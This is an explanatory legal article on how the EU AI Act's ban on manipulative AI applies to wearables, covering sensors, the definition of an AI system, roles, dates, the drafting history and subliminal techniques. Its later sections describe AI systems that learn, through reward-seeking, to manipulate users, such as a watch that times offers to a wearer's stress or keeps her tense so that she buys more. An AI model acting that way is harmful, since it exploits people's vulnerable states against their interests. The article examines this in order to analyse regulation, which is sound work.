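# The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI and how it applies to wearables

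## What do wearables measure, and whom does the AI Act bind?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright. The first, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Smartwatches, rings, headbands and other wearables raise a particular question under this ban because they measure the wearer's body for hours at a time and can respond almost immediately to what they measure.

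The Act bans certain techniques of influence when they do serious harm. People often describe this provision as a ban on using biometric or physiological data to influence someone without their knowledge or consent, but its text mentions neither such data nor consent. Nothing in the Act bans influence because it uses body data. A coaching app that times its advice by the wearer's pulse may be lawful, and a chatbot with no sensors can break the ban. Two neighbouring bans are more closely tied to body data, but neither concerns changing what anyone does. Article 5(1)(f) forbids inferring people's emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and Article 5(1)(g) forbids sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or sexual orientation. Consent appears in Article 5(1) only in a ban on AI-generated intimate images that the EU added in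 2026, as the marked-up text in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### What the sensors pick up

Most consumer wearables rely on an optical pulse sensor, which uses a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small light shines onto the skin and a detector beside it measures how much light comes back. The amount varies with the volume of blood under the skin, so the signal rises and falls with each heartbeat. Software can use this one signal to estimate heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and, more recently, blood pressure.

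It can also estimate heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats, on which most commercial "stress" scores depend. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences. If three gaps between beats last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the successive differences are 50 and −60. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the root gives about 55 milliseconds. Jamieson and colleagues compared eight brands and found that all except Apple turn heart rate variability, often together with sleep or activity data, into a score for stress, recovery or readiness. The other seven were Fitbit, Garmin, Oura, Polar, Samsung, Withings and Whoop. Outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms behind most of these scores.

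Some watches also have electrodes that measure skin conductance, or how easily a weak current crosses the skin. Conductance changes with sweat gland activity, which tends to follow changes in emotional state. The Fitbit Sense and Google's Pixel Watch 2 both have this sensor as well as the optical one.

Other signals are measured elsewhere on the body. Electromyography (EMG) measures electrical activity in muscles, so a wristband can use it to turn a finger movement into a command. *Modality vs. Morphology*, a 2026 survey of biological signals, lists gesture recognition and the decoding of intended movements among EMG's uses. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp or forehead. According to *Modality vs. Morphology*, EEG has precise timing but poor spatial resolution, and heartbeats, eye movements and nearby electrical equipment easily contaminate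 the signal. Eye trackers follow the direction of gaze, which reveals what a person attends to, and infrared cameras can also measure pupil width.

Researchers have begun to combine these signals in a single wearable. In *egoEMOTION* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, participants wore Project Aria research glasses that filmed each eye at 90 frames a second. The team added a pulse sensor to the nose pad and also recorded the pulse at the ear, where an earbud would measure it. *E3Sense* (2026) goes further by combining EEG, eye tracking and forehead skin conductance in one head-worn set-up to estimate how engaged people feel while they learn.

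A watch can detect that the wearer's body is aroused far more reliably than it can identify the cause. In *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements*, Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich (2026) had 20 people wear a Pixel Watch 2 and two research devices through rest, memory tasks, a sudden honk, slow breathing and jogging on the spot. All the devices detected the pronounced changes between these conditions, but they were much worse at distinguishing a somewhat harder memory task from an easier one.

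### From signal to influence

The path from a pulse to a prompt has more steps than the advertising suggests, and the law treats them differently. *Synheart Emotion* (2025), a system that labels emotions on a smartwatch, lays out the first five:

1. The watch samples the pulse wave 64 times a second.
2. A filter removes slow drift and fast noise, keeping frequencies between 0.5 and 8 cycles per second.
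3. Software finds the peaks and times the gaps between them.
4. It condenses the gaps into a handful of figures, such as average heart rate and heart rate variability.
5. A trained model, made up of many decision trees, converts those figures into a label ("baseline", "stress" or "amusement") with a confidence score.

Synheart Emotion ends there. A product built to change behaviour needs three more steps:

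6. A rule or a second model takes the label and selects a response: whether to act, with what content, and at which moment.
7. The device delivers the response as a message, a vibration, a sound or an offer.
8. The software records what the wearer did next and, in some designs, adjusts step 6 accordingly.

The first four steps do not influence the wearer. Step 5 can if the device displays the label, because a person told that they are "stressed" may act on it whether or not it is true. The later steps offer more opportunity for influence. Step 6 determines whether the same stress label triggers a breathing exercise or a discount on something the wearer usually resists. Step 7 determines how much the wearer notices. People can read a message and argue with it, but they may not notice a faint vibration. Step 8 matters most over time, because software that keeps whatever worked can arrive at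 a tactic that no designer specified.

The loop can also run without any message. *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* contains design notes for systems that take signals from watches, smart rings and forehead EEG and respond with stimulation while the person sleeps. The purpose is benign, and the wearer has presumably chosen it but is unaware of the individual stimuli.

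All of this can happen on the wrist. Synheart Emotion sends nothing to the cloud, and its model produces a label in 0.04 milliseconds. Keeping data on the device improves privacy, but it has little bearing on the manipulation ban, which concerns what a system does to a person's decisions.

### When device software counts as an AI system

The ban applies only to an "AI system". Article 3(1) defines this as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split this definition into seven elements and call the capacity to infer indispensable. The other elements seldom exclude a wearable. A smartwatch, for example, is a machine,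 runs without someone operating each step, and affects the physical world when it vibrates.

An engineer could program a watch to vibrate whenever the wearer's heart rate stays above 120 beats per minute for ten minutes while they sit still. Because a person wrote the whole rule and the software only carries it out, this alarm is ordinary software, not an AI system under the Act. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" from the definition of AI.

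The second watch starts with no rule for when to send prompts. It sends them at varied times, logs the hour, the wearer's pulse and movement, and whether the wearer complied, and treats compliance as a reward. After some weeks, it sends prompts when the wearer is most likely to comply. This is reinforcement learning. The European Commission lists it among the techniques that make software an AI system and gives personalised content recommendations as one of its uses.

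However, a system does not have to keep learning after it is sold to qualify as AI. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt, and the Commission reads that word literally. A model that the manufacturer trained once and then froze, such as the emotion classifier in Synheart Emotion, therefore qualifies. Software with human-written rules can also qualify, because the Commission counts expert systems that draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded.

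The difficult cases lie between the two watches. The Commission excludes software whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, and its examples are predictions that repeat an average. A third watch might find the hour at which its wearer has most often accepted offers and send every offer then. Although it has learned from the wearer's behaviour in a crude way, it might still escape the Act on the Commission's reading. A watch that used a neural network to find the same hour would not escape the Act, even though the wearer would experience no difference.

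The Commission adds to the uncertainty by mentioning linear and logistic regression, two old and widely used prediction methods, when it excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods". This could exempt any stress score that a company computes by logistic regression, or only software that makes other calculations run faster. The narrower reading better fits the accompanying examples, which concern weather models and satellite bandwidth. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and offers no exhaustive list, so a manufacturer would have to argue from the architecture and functions of its product.

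If a wearable's software is not an AI system, the manipulation ban does not apply to it, however deceptive its messages are. A complaint would then have to rest on consumer or data protection law.

### The four tiers

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or the "prohibition guidelines", describe four levels. The highest level consists of the practices banned by Article 5. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet the Act's strictest requirements. Two annexes define this level, and one of them, Annex III, includes emotion recognition. The third level carries transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The fourth covers all other systems and imposes no specific requirements. The Commission expects the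 vast majority of AI systems to fall into this last level.

These levels can overlap, so a wearable on a lower level can also fall under the top one. The manipulation ban applies to any AI system, including a fitness coach that is not listed as a high-risk use. Even a system that meets every high-risk requirement can break the ban because of how someone uses it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a product does not become high-risk merely because an outside body must check its use of the radio spectrum.

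### Provider, deployer and wearer

The Act assigns duties to people and companies by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The maker of a smart ring with a built-in AI coach is a provider if it places the system on the EU market, even if it has no office there. An independent developer who sells an AI app for someone else's watch is the provider of that app. An employer that gives its staff the ring and uses the results is a deployer. One company can be both a provider and a deployer.

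The wearer is normally neither a provider nor a deployer. Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) also exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations for such use. A woman who uses a stress tracker to plan her own evenings therefore has no obligations under the Act, but a personal trainer who uses the same tracker on paying clients acts professionally and has a deployer's duties. Criminal use does not count as purely personal either, even when nobody profits from it.

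The exemption for private use covers the user but not the manufacturer. In paragraphs 34 and 35 of the prohibition guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately. That person has no obligations, but the system remains high-risk and its provider must comply in full. If the exemption also covered manufacturers, the Act would have little effect on consumer electronics, since nearly every smartwatch ends up in private use, and the exemption would benefit the one party that can redesign the product. The Commission reasons similarly elsewhere in the guidelines, where it asks which actor is best placed to prevent a prohibited practice.

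Under the manipulation ban, a manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself against a complaint by saying that the customer chose to wear the device. The Commission expects providers to keep off the market any system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse as far as is feasible and proportionate. It suggests measures such as safer design, technical limits, user controls and clear instructions. Forbidding misuse in the terms of use helps but does not relieve the provider of all responsibility, and a deployer who ignores those terms is itself liable.

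The Act does not apply to AI systems that exist solely for scientific research, nor to development work before a product reaches the market. The Commission mentions studies of how people respond to AI-driven subliminal stimuli as permissible. Researchers can therefore use laboratory glasses and experimental headsets to test techniques that a commercial version could not use. The exemption for development work does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company cannot exempt a trial on its customers simply by calling it research.

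### Dates, and the weight of the guidelines

The Act has come into effect in stages, and the amendments of 2026 moved several of them.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the original eight bans, including the manipulation ban |
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties |
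| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

The European Union had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026. It postponed them because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities that would apply them. The delay does not affect the manipulation ban, which has applied since February 2025, although the authorities' powers to enforce it have a separate start date.

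The high-risk rules and Article 5 also treat older devices differently. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An emotion-sensing headband first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting them. Article 5 has no such exemption, so its ban on manipulative functions applies to old and new models alike.

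Both sets of Commission guidelines are non-binding, and both state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The prohibition guidelines add that their examples are indicative and that each case needs its own assessment. Whether a company follows the guidelines therefore does not determine whether it would win in court.

The guidelines still carry practical weight. Article 99(1) requires member states to take them into account when setting and applying penalties. National regulators also rely on them. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its public overview of the bans, *Prohibited practices*, on the Commission's text and calls that text important guidance. Officials will look first to the guidelines for the meaning of terms the Act leaves undefined, such as "subliminal" or "significant harm", and a manufacturer that disagrees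 with them can expect to have to explain why.

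## What does the ban on manipulative AI say?

Article 5(1)(a) is one clause of just over ninety words, and most of them narrow it. In its prohibition guidelines, the European Commission breaks the clause into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
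4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

A system breaks the ban only if it meets all four at once.

Condition 1 is usually easy to meet, since selling a device is enough. It is also broader than its equivalent in four neighbouring bans, including the ban on inferring emotions at work. Those bans cover putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose", as the full text in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* shows. The manipulation ban has no such phrase, so a company that launches a coaching app to improve people's sleep can still break the ban if the app manipulates its users.

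Condition 2 requires only one technique, though a system may combine several. Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, manipulative ones undermine free choice even when the person notices them, and deceptive ones rely on false or misleading information. Condition 3 requires comparing the person's decision with the one they would have made without the technique. Under condition 4, an authority can act before any injury occurs, and harm to people other than the user also counts. For example, if a headset manipulated an exhausted driver into staying on the road and the driver hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian's injury would count.

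The ban also requires a causal chain from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Commission requires a "plausible" link and mentions it separately from its four conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, treats it as a fifth condition. Suppose an AI system in a virtual reality headset plays a masked sound that keeps the wearer betting, and the wearer loses a year's savings. The chain is complete if the sound led to bets that the wearer would not otherwise have placed, but not if the wearer had already decided to bet the whole sum. A burn from an overheating headset may be serious, but it falls outside the chain because no distorted decision led to it.

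The guidelines support both narrow and broad readings of the ban. Paragraph 57 states that authorities should interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedoms. However, paragraph 93 cites the Act's aim of "a high level of protection" and counts indirect as well as immediate harm.

### Where body data comes in

None of the four conditions refers to body data, consent or any type of device. Proof that a watch secretly tracked its wearer's stress therefore does not by itself establish condition 2, 3 or 4. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the ban by proving that its pulse readings fall outside the legal definition of biometric data.

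The manipulation ban comes closest to addressing wearables in recital 29. Recitals guide the interpretation of the articles but cannot create a prohibition of their own. Recital 29 says that "machine-brain interfaces or virtual reality" could facilitate manipulation because they allow "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented to persons". This reason fits a virtual reality headset, which can fill the wearer's whole field of view, much better than a headband that only records brain activity.

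The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game with headgear that detects brain activity. AI trains the player's brain, without the player noticing, to reveal bank details or intimate information. The Commission stresses that the ban covers only significantly harmful cases of this kind, not brain interfaces in general.

The example fits the article awkwardly. The harm seems to come from what the system learns, and it is not obvious what decision the player has made. The covert training itself arguably changes the player's behaviour, but a company in this position would certainly contest this.

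During the negotiations, the European Parliament (2023) proposed a recital that mentioned pulse, but in support of a different ban. The recital questioned the scientific basis of systems that detect emotions from features such as facial expressions, voice and "pulse frequency", and Parliament used that doubt to justify banning emotion recognition in certain settings.

### How the wording changed

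The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, and the final text followed in 2024. The manipulation ban changed considerably between the proposal and the final text.

| | Proposal, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As in Parliament's text |
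| Aim or result | Used "in order to" distort behaviour | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | As in Parliament's text |
| Informed decision | No test | Ability to make one appreciably impaired | As in Parliament's text |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, of no stated type | As in Parliament's text |
| Probability of harm | "Likely" | "Likely" | "Reasonably likely" |
| Who suffers it | The person or another person | Also a group | Also a group |
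| Exception for therapy | None | For approved therapy with specific informed consent | None in the article |

The final Act kept Parliament's wording almost unchanged. Parliament passed the amendments as a whole by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file, and approved the final Act by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions.

Some changes widened the ban. For example, the final text can cover a fitness app that learns, without anyone planning it, to shame its users into dangerous training. The 2021 text would not have covered the app, because its messages are not subliminal and nobody intended them to distort behaviour.

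Other changes narrowed the ban. Under the 2021 wording, a company that deliberately used a subliminal signal to distort behaviour would have broken the law if the signal caused any psychological harm. The harm must now be significant, and the signal must have appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. But the final text no longer limits harm to the physical and psychological, and recital 29 mentions financial interests.

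The word "purposefully" still suggests that intent matters, but it is unclear what the word adds if an unintended effect is enough. The Commission applies it to the technique, which must be designed to undermine free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. A system can learn such a technique from its training data, or because manipulation earns it better feedback, so the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The ban does not cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. An argument for the Commission's reading is that it gives the phrase "or the effect" a function. A manufacturer could still reply that the legislators must have included "purposefully" for a reason.

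Parliament's proposed therapy exception was the only point at which consent nearly became part of the ban. It would have exempted subliminal systems used for approved therapy if the patient, or a legal guardian where applicable, had given specific informed consent. The final article has no such exception. Under Recital 29, however, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, which must meet standards such as explicit consent. A sleep headband sold as a wellness product would be unlikely to qualify under either version, since it offers neither approved therapy nor medical treatment.

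### Which early objections the final text met

The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the proposed bans on manipulation might have little practical impact. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound in lorry cabins that pushed drivers to stay at the wheel for longer than was healthy or safe, with AI used to find the most effective frequency. They thought this example bordered on the fantastical.

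They objected to the intent requirement because few vendors would admit to wanting to distort anyone's behaviour, and because a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave its customers to configure it for manipulation. The final text largely resolves this objection, because an authority can now rely on the system's effect. It also covers harm to groups, which addresses their complaint that the draft considered only harm to individuals.

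The objection to the harm requirement still stands, and is stronger than it was in 2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius adopt an account of manipulation in which the manipulator covertly exploits someone's vulnerability to use that person's decisions for the manipulator's own ends. The draft instead required harm, so a company could profit from manipulation as long as nobody was likely to be hurt. The legislators kept this requirement and raised the threshold to "significant" harm. They did not adopt the scholars' suggestion of a "reasonable person" test, such as the one in Canadian privacy law, which allows companies to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

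Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that harm can build up without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold. The legislators partly addressed this. Recital 29 now refers to harms that "may be accumulated over time", and the guidelines list cumulative effects among the factors to consider, but the article itself does not mention them. This may be the most important of the scholars' points for a device that people wear every day for years.

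One company's system may classify people, for example by emotion, and another company may use the classification to harm them. Wearables often work this way. A watch manufacturer may supply a stress score to an independent shopping app, which uses it to time its offers. The app's developer clearly deploys the technique. It is uncertain whether the manufacturer does too, because the ban covers a system that "deploys" a technique and has no rule for a system that merely makes the technique possible. The Commission makes providers and deployers answerable "within their respective responsibilities", so where one company's responsibility ends and the other's begins depends on the facts of each case.

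Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that the bans added little to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. The two texts have since moved closer together. The AI Act's test of whether someone's ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired comes almost word for word from the directive, and the Commission recommends the directive as a source of inspiration. Unlike the directive, the AI Act also covers decisions outside consumer transactions, such as those about health, driving or politics, but only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

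### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b), the vulnerability ban, applies to an AI system that exploits the vulnerabilities of a person or group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It has the same requirements of material distortion and significant harm as the manipulation ban, but an authority must show that the system exploited one of these vulnerabilities, not that it used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

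An authority also does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the vulnerabilities of children and the other protected groups already reduce that ability. An open and accurate offer that distorts behaviour and threatens significant harm might therefore break the vulnerability ban without breaking the manipulation ban.

The list of groups is closed:

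- **Age** covers everyone under 18, as well as older people whose cognitive capacities may have declined.
- **Disability** means long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder full participation in society.
- **A specific social or economic situation** includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. The Commission also accepts some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status.

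In the 2021 proposal, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covered only those due to age and disability. Parliament added social and economic situations and "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text dropped the personality traits. This matters for wearables because months of data on sleep, activity and stress might help a company guess who is impulsive or anxious. Exploiting such a guess does not in itself break the vulnerability ban. Targeting people by their phone model or how often they travel does not break it either, as the Commission considers these characteristics too loosely related to any vulnerable group.

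One of the Commission's examples is an AI-powered toy that keeps a child's interest by giving digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, exploring high shelves or handling sharp objects. The toy exploits children's curiosity and desire for rewards in a way that is likely to cause serious physical injury, and it doesn't need to hide anything to do so. A 2021 briefing had used a similar example of a talking doll. The same reasoning would apply to a children's smartwatch that gave out badges for the same dares.

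Another example is closer to the body-sensing devices that adults might wear. An AI system uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities in daily life, but it also manipulates them into buying products that promise unrealistic mental health benefits. This is likely to worsen their mental condition and waste their money. Emotion recognition is part of a legitimate service here, but the system breaches the ban by using that service to harm the people who depend on it.

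When both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at which aspect of the exploitation is dominant. For example, rapid image flashes that influence anyone's purchases fall under the manipulation ban, while insurance offers that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity fall under the vulnerability ban.

### Can exhaustion count as a vulnerability?

A watch's sensors are well suited to detecting temporary states that may make its wearer easier to influence, such as tiredness after three hours of sleep or tension that lasts all afternoon. The vulnerability ban almost certainly does not cover such a state on its own. One bad night is not a long-term impairment, and it has nothing to do with age. The Commission accepts some temporary circumstances, but only social or economic ones. It excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, which is also true of exhaustion.

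There are borderline exceptions. A person with a chronic illness that causes severe fatigue may have a disability in the legal sense. Someone exhausted from working two jobs to pay off debts might argue that the exhaustion is due to their economic situation. That argument would be stronger if the system targeted people in debt than if it targeted everyone who had slept badly and happened to include some people in debt.

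The manipulation ban is more promising. It has no list of protected groups, and the Commission notes that manipulative techniques often exploit "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence". The Commission expressly accepts that this ban may cover the exploitation of loneliness, and exhaustion should qualify in the same way. The wearer's tiredness helps to explain why a technique worked, but an authority would still have to prove all four conditions, including a manipulative technique, an appreciably impaired decision and significant harm.

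An AI system does not exploit people merely by detecting that they are exhausted. The Commission considers systems that detect a driver's fatigue and advise rest to be beneficial if they comply with safety law. By contrast, its 2021 lorry example involved a system that kept tired drivers on the road.

An adult who is tired, stressed or craving a cigarette, but who belongs to none of the listed groups, is protected only by the manipulation ban, and a breach of that ban is harder to prove. Yet a body-worn sensor might help a seller detect when someone is in such a state.

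### A ban that does depend on consent

In 2026, the EU added a ban based on consent to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A second ban, point (bb), covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent. A wearable would fall under these bans only if it produced such material, as camera glasses with an "undressing" filter would.

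Point (ba) does not require proof that the image changed anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. The recitals describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, so the legislators treated the harm as inherent in making it. The person's consent can determine whether a realistic image is lawful under point (ba), but consent is not decisive under the manipulation ban.

The new bans also treat intent and safeguards differently from the manipulation ban. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes separate conditions for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for making the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if it markets a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", achievable without significant technical modification. A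 deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material. Under the manipulation ban, a deployer can be liable for an effect it never intended, and only the Commission's non-binding guidelines mention the provider's precautions.

The legislators left points (a) and (b) unchanged when they made these additions. They could have written a similar rule for wearables, banning the use of physiological data to influence people without their explicit consent. Such a rule would be far easier to enforce, because an authority would need to prove only the use of the data, the influence and the missing consent. But unlike the present ban, it would not protect customers who had consented, however much harm the device did, and a manufacturer could ask every customer to consent during set-up.

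## When does influence through a wearable count as manipulation?

The manipulation ban turns on how an AI system influences people, and one watch can do so openly or covertly. Suppose a smartwatch tracks a woman's pulse, and one evening its software infers that she is tense. The watch vibrates too faintly for her to notice, then displays an offer for a takeaway meal, which she buys. She may be unaware of any of four facts:

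- The watch delivered a stimulus, the faint vibration.
- It measured a signal from her body.
- That signal determined when the offer arrived or what it contained.
- Her behaviour changed as a result.

She almost certainly knows that the watch measures her pulse, since that is one of the reasons she bought it. She is much less likely to know that her pulse determined when she got the offer. A company that wants to profit from her tension might not need the faint vibration that the word "subliminal" brings to mind, because an ordinary, readable message at the right moment might be enough.

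### Subliminal techniques

The Act does not define "subliminal", which has a narrow and a broad sense. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues set out both in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023), while the Act was still a draft. On the narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence people through a stimulus they do not notice. This is close to the usual meaning in psychology, where researchers distinguish two thresholds. A stimulus above the objective threshold is strong enough to affect behaviour, and one above the subjective threshold is strong enough for the person to notice. Subliminal stimuli lie between the two. If vibrations affect a wearer from strength 2 upwards, but she notices them only from strength 5, a vibration of strength 3 is subliminal for her.

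Bermúdez and colleagues point out that sensitivity to a stimulus varies between people, and that one person's varies with tiredness and attention. A watch that always vibrates at the same strength could therefore be using a subliminal technique on some of its wearers, or on one wearer only late at night. Researchers often have to ask people whether they noticed a stimulus, and some people need to be surer than others before they say yes. An authority that relied on the narrow definition of "subliminal" would have the same difficulty proving whether a wearer had noticed a vibration.

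On the broad definition, which Bermúdez and colleagues prefer, the person may perceive the stimulus perfectly well. A technique is subliminal if she is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence her, of how the influence works, or of its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs. Any one of these is enough. The two definitions give different results for the woman with the watch:

| What she does not know | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
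|---|---|---|
| The watch vibrated | Subliminal | Subliminal |
| It measured her pulse | Not subliminal | Not by itself, because measuring does not yet influence her |
| Her pulse set the timing or content of the offer | Not subliminal | Subliminal, because she does not know how the influence works |
| The offer changed what she did | Not subliminal | Subliminal, because she does not know its effect on her decision |

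Their paper describes a closely comparable experiment with make-up adverts on Facebook. Users classed by software as extroverted saw a line about dancing as if nobody were watching, while less extroverted users saw one about beauty not having to shout. Adverts that matched the predicted personality led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, although other researchers have questioned the method. Viewers could know that an advert was trying to sell them something without knowing that a prediction about their personality had determined its wording. Similarly, someone wearing a watch that times offers by pulse could recognise an offer without knowing that their pulse had determined when it appeared.

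The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibition come close to the broad definition. They require that a subliminal technique be able to influence people while they are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Most of the guidelines' examples also fit the narrow definition, such as briefly flashed images, masked sounds and tactile stimuli that cause "subtle physical sensations that are perceived unconsciously". But the guidelines also list misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, and altering people's sense of time to make them impatient or dependent. In both cases, people may consciously perceive everything the system presents. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the reference to values and opinions highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

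A practical argument for the broad definition is also that hidden stimuli seem to have weak effects. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, these effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and the stimuli seem to trigger only actions that the person already intends, although one study found that drivers used less energy when their seats vibrated imperceptibly. A recent article on AI negotiation agents warns of unconscious influence and cites a famous 1996 priming study, in which subtle cues supposedly changed people's behaviour, but Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) calls this evidence "surprisingly weak". Under the narrow definition, the law might therefore address a technique that rarely works and miss others that work better.

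However, the final Act covers manipulative techniques as well as subliminal ones, while the draft that Bermúdez and colleagues examined relied on the word "subliminal" alone. A court that followed the Commission's narrow approach could keep "subliminal" for stimuli that people do not notice and treat hidden timing as manipulation. The choice of definition would still matter in practice, because the word "purposefully" qualifies manipulative techniques and not subliminal ones. On the broad definition, an authority could treat pulse-timed offers as subliminal without having to show that a person or an AI system had purposefully manipulated the wearer.

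### Techniques that manipulate or deceive

Recital 29 extends the ban's protection to people who notice a manipulative technique but cannot control or resist it. The European Commission gives the example of "sensory manipulation", in which background audio or images alter people's moods, perhaps by making them anxious, and so change their behaviour enough to cause significant harm. Earbuds could do this with music that the wearer hears clearly but may not know the purpose of. The software could use a pulse sensor to check whether the music was working.

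Another of the Commission's examples is "personalised manipulation", in which a system tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or exploits an individual weakness. Months of readings from a wearable might show that one man ignores most offers but accepts them after two nights of bad sleep. Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, a test that comes from consumer law. That test is poorly suited to a prompt timed to one man's sleep, so the Commission allows authorities to consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly tailored. They would still need a record of what he saw and when. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite a legal scholar's warning that companies may generate too many personalised versions to monitor or recover.

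For its point that a system can learn manipulation without anyone planning it, the Commission relies on the paper by Carroll and colleagues, who analyse such systems through four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Their example is a system that recommends posts, but the reasoning carries over to a watch that recommends purchases:

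1. At time *t*, the software observes the wearer's state *s<sub>t</sub>*, such as how tense she seems.
2. It selects an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, such as sending an offer or staying silent.
3. It receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>* if she buys.

If the software maximises each reward separately, it may learn to send offers when she is tense. If it maximises the sum *r<sub>t</sub>* + *r<sub>t+1</sub>* + *r<sub>t+2</sub>* and so on, it also has an incentive to influence her later states. If tense people buy more, prompts that keep her tense would raise this sum, even if the prompts themselves sold nothing. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system with such an incentive may not act on it, because it may have too little data or training. Designers can also limit what the system can do, or train it as if its actions had no effect on the wearer's mood.

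Intent is harder to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues use the term for behaviour that can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning towards an objective, without claiming that the system has a mind. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If the woman starts working nights, her tense hours move to the morning and the offers move with them, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Such a test could help an authority apply the Commission's distinction between purposeful and "merely incidental" manipulation, though it would not distinguish a harmful system from a helpful one, since a good sleep coach would also adapt.

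*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper about chatbots, suggests attributing intent to an AI without looking inside the system, based on what its designers wanted, what the product is for, what the user intended or what effects were foreseeable. The foreseeability test resembles negligence. A company that trained its software on sales, and then saw sales cluster after its customers' worst nights, would struggle to argue that the pattern was unforeseeable.

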